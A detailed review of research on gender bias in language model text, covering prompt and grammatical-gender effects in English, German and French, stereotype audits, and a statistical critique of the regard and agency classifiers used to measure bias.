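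There are two plausible reasons why the prompts matter so much. The models may have learned different patterns from different kinds of text, since fables and picture books are full of male animals and recent writing about professions often features women. Developers may also have worked on the cases that critics test most. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have trained their models on stories about doctors and flight attendants but not bears. There is no direct evidence from inside the companies for either explanation, and both may be true.

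A statement such as "GPT-4o over-represents women" is incomplete without the prompt. If the same model generated one training set of workplace stories and another of bedtime stories, the two sets would have opposite gender imbalances.

### Languages with grammatical gender

The grammar of the prompt can also affect the result in German and French. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairly small chat models in German. Six of the prompts asked for a description of a person without hinting at gender, and each model generated about 2,000 responses to them in total.

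Every model described one gender more often than the other, but which gender varied by model. Claude 3 Haiku described women 93% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 71%, EuroLLM 70% and GPT-4o mini 64%. Mistral Nemo described men 72% of the time, and three other open models also described men more often. GPT-4o mini described mostly women here, although its English children's stories were mostly about men. When the person is left unspecified, there is evidently no single default gender across genres and languages.

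German has two common neutral words for a human being, the grammatically feminine *die Person* and the grammatically masculine *der Mensch*. Neither indicates the individual's actual gender. The prompts used both, and in 80% of GPT-4o mini's descriptions, the person's gender matched the grammar. If half of the prompts used each word, GPT-4o mini described a woman about 94% of the time after *Person* and about 34% of the time after *Mensch*. A researcher who used only one of these words would have found a strong lean toward women or toward men and might have attributed it to the model's stereotypes.

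French raises a different problem, because writers traditionally use masculine nouns for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. Psychological experiments have found that readers of these "masculine generics" tend to imagine men. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2026) looked for such nouns in six models' answers to general requests in French, using a database of more than 16,000 nouns for people. About 28% of the answers used masculine generics in a biased way when the request contained none, compared with about 79% when it contained one. The models rarely chose gender-fair wording on their own.

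The jump from 28% to 79% suggests that the models largely copy the user's style, though requests that mention people are also more likely to get answers about people. Masculine generics are ordinary French, so a model that uses them may be no more biased than a newspaper, and these rates need to be compared with rates in human writing.

Counting characters does not detect this kind of bias. An answer about "les étudiants" has no characters to count, but the reader may still picture a group of young men.

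### How the characters are portrayed

A model can write about women and men equally often and still portray them in stereotyped ways. Gnadt and colleagues gave eight models 457 German prompts that each contained a stereotype, such as working on a construction site or being bad at multitasking, and checked whether the gender of the person in the generated text matched the stereotype. The genders matched 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected from random choice, so the effect was consistent but moderate.

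The number of women in a model's text is a poor measure of how stereotyped the text is. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the strongest preference for women when the prompt was neutral. Men were rare in its text, but when it described one in response to a stereotyped prompt, the stereotype was a male one 79% of the time.

In another test, they specified the person's gender and compared the vocabulary. Words about football appeared more often in descriptions of men, and words about art and fashion in descriptions of women. Finkley and colleagues also cite Mickel and others, who found that models still described women and men differently after the number of women had increased. The reference letters that Wan and colleagues studied are an extreme case, because the user decides who appears and only the portrayal can vary.

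*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), from the company Giskard, is the widest audit of this kind, with about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. The models came from ten providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Alibaba, and one of the newest was Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt combined one of 79 facts about the main character, such as a low income or a job in agriculture, with one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the facts and situations by hand. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's gender, age, job, religion and other attributes.

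The researchers looked for attributes that appeared together unusually often. For a fact $a$ in the prompt and an attribute $b$ in the story, they calculated

$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

and kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. They ended up with 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated how harmful these were, with about eight people judging each one.

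Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, and roughly 200 harmless ones. These totals cover all the attributes, not only gender. For gender, administrative jobs were associated with women in all ten languages, and all 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. In the other direction, only 3 of the 23 models gave a character an administrative job at least twice as often as usual when the prompt specified a woman.

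Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and a high score on a standard bias test did not seem to help much. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that such scores measure whether a model recognises a stereotype when asked, which is easier than avoiding one while writing a story.

Their method probably misses many gender stereotypes, because a lift of 2 is hard to reach for a large group. Suppose 40% of a model's characters are women, and 85% of its administrative workers are. The lift is about 2.1, so the pair counts. If 60% of another model's characters are women, and all of its administrative workers are, the lift is only 1.7, and the pair doesn't count. The more of a model's characters are women, the less able this test is to detect that it puts them in stereotyped jobs. The small number of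 associations found between women and particular jobs is therefore weak evidence that such stereotypes have faded.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce the number of associations, including harmful ones, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. That would make sense if the request for diversity mainly changes who appears, not what they do.

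### Overcorrection or incomplete correction?

Researchers disagree about what these results show about chat training. Some think developers tried to counter the male bias of earlier models and overcorrected. Others think developers made the models write more female characters but never dealt with the stereotypes.

*Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024) was an early paper to argue that GPT models overcorrect for gender stereotypes. Fulgu and Capraro wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, one with a stereotype about girls and the other with one about boys, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to imagine the writer of each sentence. Each model saw every sentence ten times. GPT-3.5 attributed "I love playing fotbal! Im practicing with my cosin Michael" to a girl all ten times.

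Each answer received a score for its distance from the stereotype: 0 for the expected gender, 1 for the opposite one and 0.5 for a non-binary writer. For sentences stereotypically associated with girls, the average was close to 0 in all three models. For those associated with boys, it was 0.54 in GPT-3.5, 0.31 in GPT-4 and 0.25 in GPT-4o. The models therefore often attributed a sentence about liking football to a girl but hardly ever attributed one about liking ballet to a boy, although this difference shrank in the newer models.

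In their second set of experiments, on violence, GPT-4 rated its agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Asked whether it was acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, it answered 1 all 50 times. For harassing a man, the average was 3.3. For abuse, the averages were 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, which is worse, the averages were 4.3 for a woman and 4.7 for a man, which was not a significant difference. When GPT-4 ranked the same acts directly by how wrong they were, it did not distinguish between female and male victims.

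Fulgu and Capraro argue that chat training caused this. They reason that if the model had just learned a general protectiveness towards women from its training text, it should also have objected more to torturing a woman than a man. But the difference appeared only for harassment and abuse, which are central to public debates about gender. This is a decent argument, but it is indirect because they didn't test a base model. They also point out that GPT-3.5 often mentioned "diversity" when asked to explain its choice, though a model's explanation of its own answer is poor evidence of the cause.

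The schoolchild experiment also has a simpler explanation. A model that imagines a girl more often, regardless of the sentence, would produce the same asymmetry because nearly all its errors would be on the boys' sentences. In the formula above, such a model has a high $a$ and an ordinary stereotype $b$. Neutral sentences would have helped to separate the two, but every sentence in the experiment either described a stereotype of girls or boys or stated the gender outright.

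A different kind of test found a reversal in one model. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted a psychological test in which people sort words and take longer when the sorting rule goes against a stereotype. They used five models that generate written reasoning before they answer, and measured the length of the reasoning instead of the time. One rule put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and another did the reverse. They also tested mathematics and science against the arts.

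On these gender tests, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B generated longer reasoning when the rule contradicted the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was longer when the rule matched the stereotype, by 48 to 67 tokens on average. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause. This is less certain because Claude's reasoning named the psychological test almost three times as often when the rule contradicted the stereotype, so recognising the test doesn't explain the longer reasoning when the rule matched it. Sorting names is also very different from writing stories, and longer reasoning may only mean that an instruction was unusual.

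The high share of women in stories about jobs fits the overcorrection view. Incomplete correction alone would leave doctors and lawyers between the old male majority and an even split, but in GPT-3.5's stories at least 80% of them were women. The ratings in *StereoTales* also suggest that gender has had special attention. When the 23 models rated how harmful the associations were, they rated those about gender slightly more harmful than the human panel did, and those about age, income, education and religion less harmful.

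But overcorrection doesn't describe chat models in general. It doesn't fit the male heroes in GPT-4o's children's stories or the male bears and dogs in GPT-5.1's text. GPT-5.1 leaned further towards male animals than the older GPT-4o. Half of the models in the German study preferred men. In these cases there is either no correction or far too little.

The incomplete correction view fits the evidence on roles better. The ranking of occupations, the traits in children's stories and the German stereotype prompts all still show the old associations, including in models that write mostly female characters. In the formula, $a$ has gone past zero for many jobs, while $b$ is still well above zero. The two views concern different quantities, so they are compatible, at least for stories about work.

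It is harder to say whether chat training is responsible for either. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019. GPT-2 XL wrote about men in 82% of its stories, which they take as evidence that chat training produced the female majority. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller, and its training text was different.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative. The female lean that Gadhia and colleagues found in OLMo 3 was already present in the base version and grew with chat training, so training text and chat training both seem to contribute, at least in that model. The animal prompt would be a good next test because it is an unfinished sentence, which base models can also complete. Running it on both versions of OLMo 3 would show whether the lack of female animals and the frequent "it" also appear in the base version.

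## Classifiers trained on model text that people labelled

In 2019, Sheng and colleagues used GPT-2's output to build one of the first detectors trained on model-written text with human labels. Researchers were still using it in 2026.

### From 6,000 continuations to 212 training sentences

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings with XYZ as a placeholder for a person. Five were respect prompts, which invite a description of someone ("XYZ was known for", "XYZ was regarded as"), and five were occupation prompts ("XYZ worked as", "XYZ earned money by"). They replaced XYZ with each of six phrases ("the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" and "the straight person"), which made 60 openings. GPT-2 continued each one 100 times.

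To choose a varied sample for labelling, the researchers cut each continuation to one sentence and scored it with VADER, a program that rates emotional tone using a word list and a few rules. For each opening, they drew three sentences that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative, 360 in all. They then masked the group, so that "The woman had a job" became "XYZ had a job", and three people labelled each sentence. For 302 sentences, a majority of the labellers chose positive, neutral or negative. The researchers discarded the rest and trained the detector on 212 of the 302.

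Masking words such as "woman" limits the effect of the annotators' own attitudes and also protects the detector from bias in the training text. If GPT-2 writes more negative sentences about women and the word "woman" is left in, the detector can reduce its errors by treating that word as a sign of a negative sentence. A detector that does this will find bias against women even in text that treats both genders alike.

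However, the mask leaves pronouns in place, and these can still reveal gender, as in one of the published examples, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy". The mask also hides double standards, because a masked sentence can have only one label. Many readers might think worse of a mother than of a father who "missed every school play because of work".

### Regard and sentiment

The annotators labelled each sentence for sentiment (its overall tone) and for regard (how it would make most people see the person described). Under the guidelines for regard, working as a doctor is positive, working as an escort is negative and working as a waitress has no clear effect. Being murdered by a neighbour also has no effect, because it reveals nothing about the victim's character.

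A sentence's sentiment can be more positive or more negative than the impression it gives of the person described. Two sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral because no word in it is emotional, but most people think badly of pimps. A sentence about someone known for his kindness who died alone has a sad tone but still makes the reader think well of him.

To measure how far the annotators agreed, Sheng and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

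$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For regard, kappa was 0.49 with all six answer options and 0.67 with only positive, neutral and negative. The higher value means that two annotators gave the same label to roughly 78% of the sentences.

The extra options were for nonsense and for two kinds of mixed sentence. One kind described someone in a way that many people would admire and many others would dislike. The guidelines' examples are someone "aggressive in defending her policies" and an "accommodating person who does what others tell him to". The first is agentic language and the second is communal, and gender stereotypes often appear in such wording. Any sentence that most annotators put in this category was left out of the training data, so the detector learned from the easier cases.

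Measuring regard as well as sentiment adds much more information for sentences about jobs than for descriptions. The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same sentences (1 means identical rankings).

| Scores compared | Respect prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER's sentiment and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

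Descriptions contain adjectives such as "kind" or "cruel", which set the tone and affect how people see the person described. Job titles convey status without emotional words.

Selecting sentences with VADER works against this purpose. VADER rates the sentence about the pimp as neutral, so sentences like it could not enter the sample. The annotators therefore saw few of the cases that had motivated the idea of regard.

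### A test on 30 sentences

The BERT detector labelled 79% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 57% for VADER and 58% for the best of the older networks that the researchers tried. These are large differences, but the test had only 30 sentences. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ sentences, an approximate 95% range is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 64% to 94% for BERT and 39% to 75% for VADER. The ranges overlap, but the comparison is a little firmer than the overlap suggests because both programs labelled the same sentences. BERT got about seven more of them right. Sheng and colleagues averaged BERT's accuracy over five training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of sentences.

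The comparison was probably also biased against VADER. The sample included only sentences that VADER had rated positive or negative, but 11 of the 30 had neutral regard. If the test used the same cut-offs, VADER could not have rated any sentence neutral, so its highest possible score was 19 out of 30, or 63%.

The test set is too small to show whether the detector is equally accurate for women and men. Only two of the six groups were "the woman" and "the man", so roughly ten test sentences in total would be about a woman or a man.

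Sheng, Chang and colleagues later improved the detector. For *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), they had people label 2,400 new GPT-2 continuations. They compared the average human and automatic scores for 24 combinations of group and prompt type, and found a correlation of 0.69. This correlation supports using the detector to compare groups, but averages can hide many errors on single sentences. They used the new labels to train a version on about 1,700 sentences, which scored 84% on a new test set, according to *nlg-bias* (2019), the project's code repository.

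### Men fare worse in descriptions, women in jobs

Sheng and colleagues then ran the original detector on 500 new GPT-2 continuations for each group and type of prompt. For prompts about respect, GPT-2 wrote more negative text about men than about women. For prompts about occupation, it wrote more negative text about women, and "prostitute" was a frequent job. Averaging over all ten openings would have mixed these opposite results and made GPT-2 look more even-handed than it was.

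The results changed again with other openings. *BOLD* (2021), a test whose openings come from Wikipedia articles, used the same detector, which rated 33% of GPT-2's continuations about women as negative, compared with 28% of those about men. Women also had fewer positive continuations. The study checked its measures of sentiment, toxicity and gendered wording against human ratings, but not its measure of regard, so the detector's accuracy on this very different text is unknown.

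### The German classifier

Kraft, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in German Language Generation*, rebuilt the detector for German. They found GPT-2's sentences too implausible and too similar to one another, so they asked people to write the training sentences. They instructed each writer to describe "die Person" (the person) positively, neutrally or negatively. Five other people then labelled the sentences. These annotators agreed well with one another (an average kappa of 0.80), but their labels matched the instructions less well (0.58), so studies that use the instruction itself as the label may mislabel some sentences.

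The first detector that Kraft and colleagues trained was biased, giving different ratings to sentences that differed only in whether the subject was "die Frau" (the woman) or "der Mann" (the man). The openings of the training sentences were neutral, but many writers had completed them with words that reveal gender, such as *Kundenberaterin* (a female account manager), so the detector could link gender to regard. Kraft and colleagues marked any gender a sentence implied and inserted a matching subject, then divided the remaining sentences between female and male subjects so that both appeared about equally often. When they repeated the check, the difference was no longer significant.

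The corrected detector correctly classified 78% of 227 human-written test sentences and 77% of 362 sentences from a German version of GPT-2. These results are much better evidence than the 30-sentence test because the margin of error is only about five percentage points and the second set comes from a different source than the training data.

Kraft and colleagues used this classifier to compare how GPT-3 and a German GPT-2 wrote about women and men. Both models wrote more positive descriptions of women than of men, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-2. This seemed to conflict with earlier evidence of stereotypes against women, so they read the sentences and drew up keyword lists for caregiving, sexualisation and perpetration (violence, crime and drug-taking). They repeated the analysis in English with the detector that Sheng and colleagues had released.

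| Model | Caregiving in positive text (women / men) | Sexualisation in negative text (women / men) | Perpetration in negative text (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German GPT-2 | 12% / 7% | 10% / 3% | 5% / 25% |
| GPT-3 in German | 17% / 5% | 6% / 3% | 5% / 13% |
| English GPT-2 | 23% / 6% | 20% / 4% | 20% / 37% |
| GPT-3 in English | 21% / 6% | 10% / 5% | 10% / 25% |

In the German text, the detector rated 80% to 90% of the caregiving sentences as positive. Part of the apparent advantage for women therefore came from a stereotype of women as mothers, nurses and homemakers, but at least three quarters of the positive sentences about women in every row of the table had no caregiving keyword. The researchers built the keyword lists from the models' output, so the lists are suited to finding patterns the researchers had already noticed. A stronger test would remove the caregiving sentences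 and check whether the detector still rated sentences about women more positively.

The other two columns may help explain the reversal in the 2019 results. A model can describe a man as a criminal when the prompt is about reputation, and a woman as a prostitute when the prompt is about work.

### Flattering stereotypes

Psychologists call the pattern in the caregiving sentences benevolent sexism, which praises women in ways that keep them in a limited role. The theory of ambivalent sexism, which Peter Glick and Susan Fiske proposed in 1996, distinguishes it from hostile sexism, which is openly negative about women. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) gives "Women should be cherished and protected by men" as an example of benevolent sexism and "Women are too easily offended" as an example of hostile sexism. People who agree more with one kind also tend to agree more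 with the other, according to research summarized in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025).

Praise can do harm when it takes the place of other descriptions. If a model often calls women "attractive" and seldom calls them "professional", its text as a whole gives a narrow picture of women, even though each sentence is pleasant.

Even a perfect regard detector, which scores how favourably a text describes someone, cannot find a stereotype made up of favourable descriptions. If a model writes 100 sentences about devoted mothers and 100 about brilliant male engineers, the detector rates all 200 as positive and reports no gap between women and men. The stereotype is in how the model distributes the two roles across the texts, which no single sentence can show, especially once a mask has hidden the gender. To find it, a researcher has to record what each text is about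 and compare women with men, as Kraft and colleagues did with their keywords. They advise against using regard as the only measure.

Regard catches some stereotypes. A doctor counts as positive and a waitress as neutral, so a model that makes men doctors and women waitresses will show a gap in regard. The measure misses stereotypes in which the woman's role also counts as positive.

Newer models also show this kind of flattery. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that models used more words for warmth than for competence when describing most of the groups it tested. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports a bias in favour of women when models assign blame.

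Benevolent sexism doesn't always sound positive. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) ran a sentiment classifier on 886 sexist speeches. The classifier rated 87% of the hostile speeches and 77% of the benevolent ones as negative. It measured sentiment, not regard, and parliamentary debate is unusually combative. Still, the result suggests that searching for positive sentences would miss many examples of benevolent sexism.

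The problem is more serious when developers use regard to correct a model or its training data. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed negative sentences about ethnic and other groups from a sample of web text until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. As intended, the word "terrorist" became less than half as likely to appear in sentences about Arab people, but "hospitality", which reflects a flattering stereotype, became slightly more likely.

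### Later use and criticism

The regard classifier soon became a standard tool. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) expanded the 60 openings to 214,460 by inserting hundreds of other identities, as in "The Catholic grandmother worked as", and scored the continuations with the classifier. *BOLD* had earlier used it only for gender and race, because the classifier's training data covered few groups.

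Hugging Face offers the detector as a measurement that anyone can run with a few lines of code. In the example on its *Regard* page, "xyz are described as mean" scores 0.95 for neutral, and "xyz are thought of as being too ambitious" scores 0.97 for negative. Most readers would probably find "mean" the worse description. Two sentences are too few to judge overall accuracy, but they are a good reason to read some of the scored text before trusting an average.

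Recent studies apply the detector to newer models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) subtracts the negative regard of the matching Wikipedia text from that of the model's text, so that a model is not penalised for an accurate account of a grim subject. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared three small Gemma base models from Google. They subtracted women's share of positive, neutral and negative text from men's and averaged the size of the three gaps:

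$$\overline{|\Delta|} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{pos}}| + |\Delta_{\text{neu}}| + |\Delta_{\text{neg}}|}{3}$$

With the *BOLD* openings, Gemma 3 1B had an average gap of 5.4 percentage points, mainly because its text about men was less often positive. VaultGemma, whose training limits the influence of any single example, had a gap of 0.75 points. With another set of openings, VaultGemma had the larger gap, at 2.35 points compared with 0.9 for Gemma 3.

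Tenorio and colleagues treat a smaller gap as fairer. That is reasonable for favourability, but the formula ignores the direction of each gap, and a score of zero is possible even with the mothers and engineers above. They also leave out sentences that the detector labels "other", a category used in later versions for ambiguous cases. Descriptions such as "accommodating" and "aggressive" may therefore be dropped from the results, as they were from the original training data.

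The regard classifier may also miss a lot in ordinary prose. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, applied several scoring programs to RedditBias, a collection of Reddit comments about different groups. Average regard differed by less than 0.02 between majority and minority groups, while toxicity scores differed by up to 0.125. The survey suggests that the regard classifier may be fairer to these groups or may be missing harmful nuance. It is hard to tell these explanations apart without human labels for the same comments.

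Udagawa and colleagues think the training data is too narrow, because every sentence begins with a template such as "XYZ was regarded as". They trained a replacement on varied sentences from the web that the language model Mixtral had labelled, whereas the 2019 data was written by a model and labelled by people. The new detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.82 on a test set whose labels the researchers had double-checked with two Mixtral models. That score mostly measures how well the detector reproduces Mixtral's labels, which Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge may be biased too.

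## Classifiers trained on text written to order

In a small unpublished study, Alsharabi trained a bias classifier on stories written by GPT-3.5. The model wrote 800 stories, 400 in English and 400 in Arabic, and was asked to make half of them biased and half unbiased. The only label on each story was which kind had been requested. The requests covered eight kinds of bias, including gender, nationality, age, marital status and physical appearance.

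Alsharabi then trained GPT-2 on 320 stories, kept 40 for validation, and tested the model on another 40. It labelled 97.5% of the test stories correctly. GPT-3.5, which had written all the stories, labelled 45% of the test stories correctly and 53% overall. Alsharabi concludes that a model can write biased text without being able to recognise the bias, and that specialised training corrects this.

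### 39 stories out of 40

A score of 97.5% on 40 stories means one mistake. The simple formula for a 95% range, which worked for Sheng and colleagues' 30 sentences, gives 92.7% to 102.3% here, which is impossible. The Wilson interval handles scores close to 100% better. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ examples, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

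This gives a range of about 87% to 99.6%. Even the low end is far above what guessing would achieve, so the classifier learned to tell the two sets of stories apart.

But the range only accounts for chance in the choice of test stories, not for wrong labels. Suppose 20 of the 40 test stories were labelled biased because the request asked for bias, but GPT-3.5 wrote six of them without any. A careful reader would call those six unbiased and score 34 out of 40, or 85%. A classifier that couldn't detect bias, but had learned to detect some trace of the request, could score 100% and rank above the reader.

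For example, a model asked for an unbiased story might set it in a village where everyone is welcome "regardless of background", and a classifier could do very well by looking for that phrase. GPT-3.5 also gave reasons for the bias in its biased stories and rated each one from 1 to 5. Alsharabi doesn't describe removing this material before training. If any of it stayed in the text, the classifier's task was trivial. Testing on 40 held-back stories doesn't solve this problem, because they come from the same source and would contain the same traces.

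GPT-3.5's own score casts more doubt on the labels. It got 18 of 40 right, which is consistent with guessing (the Wilson interval is 31% to 60%). Perhaps it couldn't recognise stereotypes that it had produced on request. Or perhaps many of the "biased" stories weren't noticeably biased, in which case GPT-2's 97.5% would be a worse result than it looks. Two or three people could have settled this by reading the 40 stories in an afternoon.

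The test provides almost no evidence about gender bias in particular. If the eight kinds of bias were equally common, only two or three of the test stories were about gender.

### The first agency classifier

Wan and colleagues also had their training text written to order, but they asked for a narrower contrast than "biased" and "unbiased" because they needed to measure agentic and communal language in reference letters. Earlier research on letters written by people had found that letters for women used more communal wording and that readers consider agentic candidates more hirable, so a letter can praise a woman warmly and still hurt her chances.

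To train a classifier, Wan and colleagues took biographies from a collection of web pages and had ChatGPT write an agentic and a communal version of each, using a prompt with definitions and a few examples. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the dataset, giving it as 400 biographies per category and as about 600 in total. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it had between 60 and 80 texts. A BERT model scored around 90% on the test set.

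This test again used text from the same source as the training data. Worse, it measured the wrong task, because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on whole biographies but then used it to label individual sentences in letters.

The following year, Wan and Chang tested the old classifier on 373 sentences with labels that people had checked. It classified 66.49% of them correctly.

The change from biographies to single sentences could by itself explain the drop in accuracy from 90% to 66%, even though the labels also changed from instruction labels to human ones. A biography contains many clues and a sentence only one or two. If a classifier labels 66.5% of single sentences correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over a biography of 13 sentences will be correct about 89% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because real errors aren't independent and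 BERT doesn't vote, but the old classifier may never have been any better at single sentences than it was in the later test.

### Paired rewrites and a three-way vote

Wan and Chang designed the new classifier around single sentences from the start. They split Wikipedia biographies into sentences and dropped the first two and the last sentence of each biography, which usually give dates and current status and contain little about character. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every remaining sentence in both styles, so each person, job and pronoun initially appeared equally often in both classes.

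The two native speakers who relabelled the sentences could also choose "neutral", or mark a sentence as incomplete or meaningless. Each speaker's label counted as one vote, and so did the requested style. In the very few cases where all three differed, a third annotator decided the label.

The final dataset has 1,914 agentic and 1,810 communal sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote equal numbers of each, so the checking must have removed or relabelled more communal rewrites than agentic ones, and some sentences no longer have a counterpart of the other type.

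The vote gives the request a lot of weight. If one annotator agrees with it and the other doesn't, the request wins, and only two annotators who agree with each other can overrule it. Wan and Chang don't report how often that happened, but one can estimate it from their Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 among the three sets of labels. With two almost equally common labels, chance agreement is about 0.5, so

$$P_o = 0.5 + 0.90 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.95$$

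The 95% figure is the average agreement between any two of the three votes. When one vote differs from the other two, one of the three pairs agrees, so if $d$ is the share of sentences with a split vote, $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}d = 0.95$ and $d$ is about 7.5%. If each of the three votes was the odd one out equally often, the annotators overruled the request in about 2.5% of the sentences.

So the final labels are nearly the same as the instruction labels, which isn't necessarily a flaw. The annotators were instructed to judge each sentence as it stood, and they mostly chose the label that GPT-3.5 had been prompted to write for. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 followed its prompts, and Alsharabi's study has no comparable evidence.

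The evidence is a little weaker than a kappa of 0.90 suggests, partly because Wan and Chang calculated it after removing the ambiguous sentences. The annotators also worked from the same definitions and two example sentences that GPT-3.5 had received, one describing "an achievement-oriented individual" in charge of people and projects, and the other "a people-oriented individual" who was part of various teams. Annotators who have just read these examples will find it easy to sort sentences that imitate them.

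### What 91.69% measures

A BERT model trained on this dataset correctly labelled 342 of the 373 test sentences (91.69%). The 95% confidence interval is about 89% to 94%, so chance affects this result much less than Alsharabi's. RoBERTa scored 91.33%, and a fine-tuned Llama 2, a much larger model, scored 88.20%.

The three-way vote can't have changed this figure much, because only about 7.5% of the labels were in dispute. Removing ambiguous sentences could have had a much larger effect. Suppose one in five of GPT-3.5's rewrites was too ambiguous to keep. If the classifier is right about 91.69% of the clear sentences and half of the others, its accuracy on everything GPT-3.5 wrote would be about 83%. Wan and Chang don't report how many sentences they actually removed.

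Real letters also contain many sentences that are neither agentic nor communal, such as "I have known Ms Ortiz since 2019". The classifier has no neutral label, so it has to label each of these as agentic or communal.

Wan and Chang compare their result with word lists, the usual method in earlier work, which scored 46.65%. This baseline is weak because the word-list method apparently labeled every test sentence communal. Of the 373 test sentences, 174 are communal, so labeling them all communal would give both the reported score of 46.65% and the reported macro-F1 of 31.81. Perhaps the method found no listed words in most sentences and treated ties as communal. Labeling every sentence agentic would have scored 53.35%.

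The word lists may well be poor at this task. A list of words like "assertive" and "ambitious" will miss "She took over the failing clinic and doubled its budget", which is plainly agentic. But the 46.65% doesn't measure how poor the lists are. A fairer test would have let them abstain when they found no match and scored them on the rest.

### What the classifiers found in letters

Wan and colleagues ran their 2023 classifier on letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open chat model. They gave each model male and female versions of biographies, changing the name and pronouns but not the career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters, and Alpaca wrote 4,228 usable ones.

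In both models' letters, the share of agentic sentences was higher for men, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance ($t = 10.47$ for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca). A $t$ value grows with the number of letters, however, so it doesn't show how large a difference is. With $n$ letters per gender, one can convert it to a standardised difference:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For ChatGPT, with 3,014 letters per gender, $d$ is about 0.27. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average letter for a man was more agentic than about 61% of the letters for women. The bias is real but modest, and would be hard to see in any one pair of letters.

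It matters here that the classifier was so inaccurate on sentences. Suppose it recognises a share $s$ of agentic sentences and a share $c$ of communal ones, and that these rates are the same in text about men and women. If the true agentic shares are $a_m$ and $a_w$, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (s + c - 1)\,(a_m - a_w)$$

If a classifier is 66.5% accurate on both classes, the measured difference is 0.33 times the true one, so a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.3 points. At 91.7% accuracy, it would appear as 8.3 points. Errors of this kind can shrink a measured difference but can't create one, so the 2023 result is more convincing than the classifier's accuracy suggests.

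Errors that depend on gender are more dangerous. BERT learned from ordinary text before it was fine-tuned, and it may still associate "she" slightly with communal traits. One could test this by changing only the pronouns in a set of sentences and checking whether the labels change, as Kraft and colleagues did with "die Frau" and "der Mann" for their German classifier.

The study used another classifier to find invented content, meaning sentences in a letter that didn't follow from the biography. In both models, the invented sentences in letters about women were significantly less agentic than the letters as a whole. Wan and colleagues interpret this as the models amplifying gender bias when they invent content.

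Their figures for men undermine this interpretation. For men, they tested whether the invented sentences were *more* agentic than the full letter, and the p-value was 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the invented sentences were clearly less agentic for men as well. Models that have no more facts to use probably tend to add that someone is a joy to work with, whoever the letter is about. The drop might still be larger for women, but these tests don't compare women with men.

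### What they found in biographies and reviews

With the new classifier, Wan and Chang tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three kinds of text. The 5,400 prompts stated the person's gender and race, as in a request for a biography of a 30-year-old Black female chef. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the classifier labelled agentic. (The paper reports the agentic share minus the communal share, which makes every gender difference twice as large as it is here.)

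| Text | Writer | About men | About women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | People | 68.9 | 63.8 | 5.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 42.5 | 38.3 | 4.2 |
| | Mistral | 57.9 | 52.5 | 5.4 |
| | Llama 3 | 56.3 | 52.0 | 4.3 |
| Professor review | People | 78.8 | 77.8 | 0.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 3.3 |
| | Mistral | 43.6 | 39.5 | 4.1 |
| | Llama 3 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 5.8 |
| Reference letter | Models, in the 2023 study | 57.5 | 55.2 | 2.3 |
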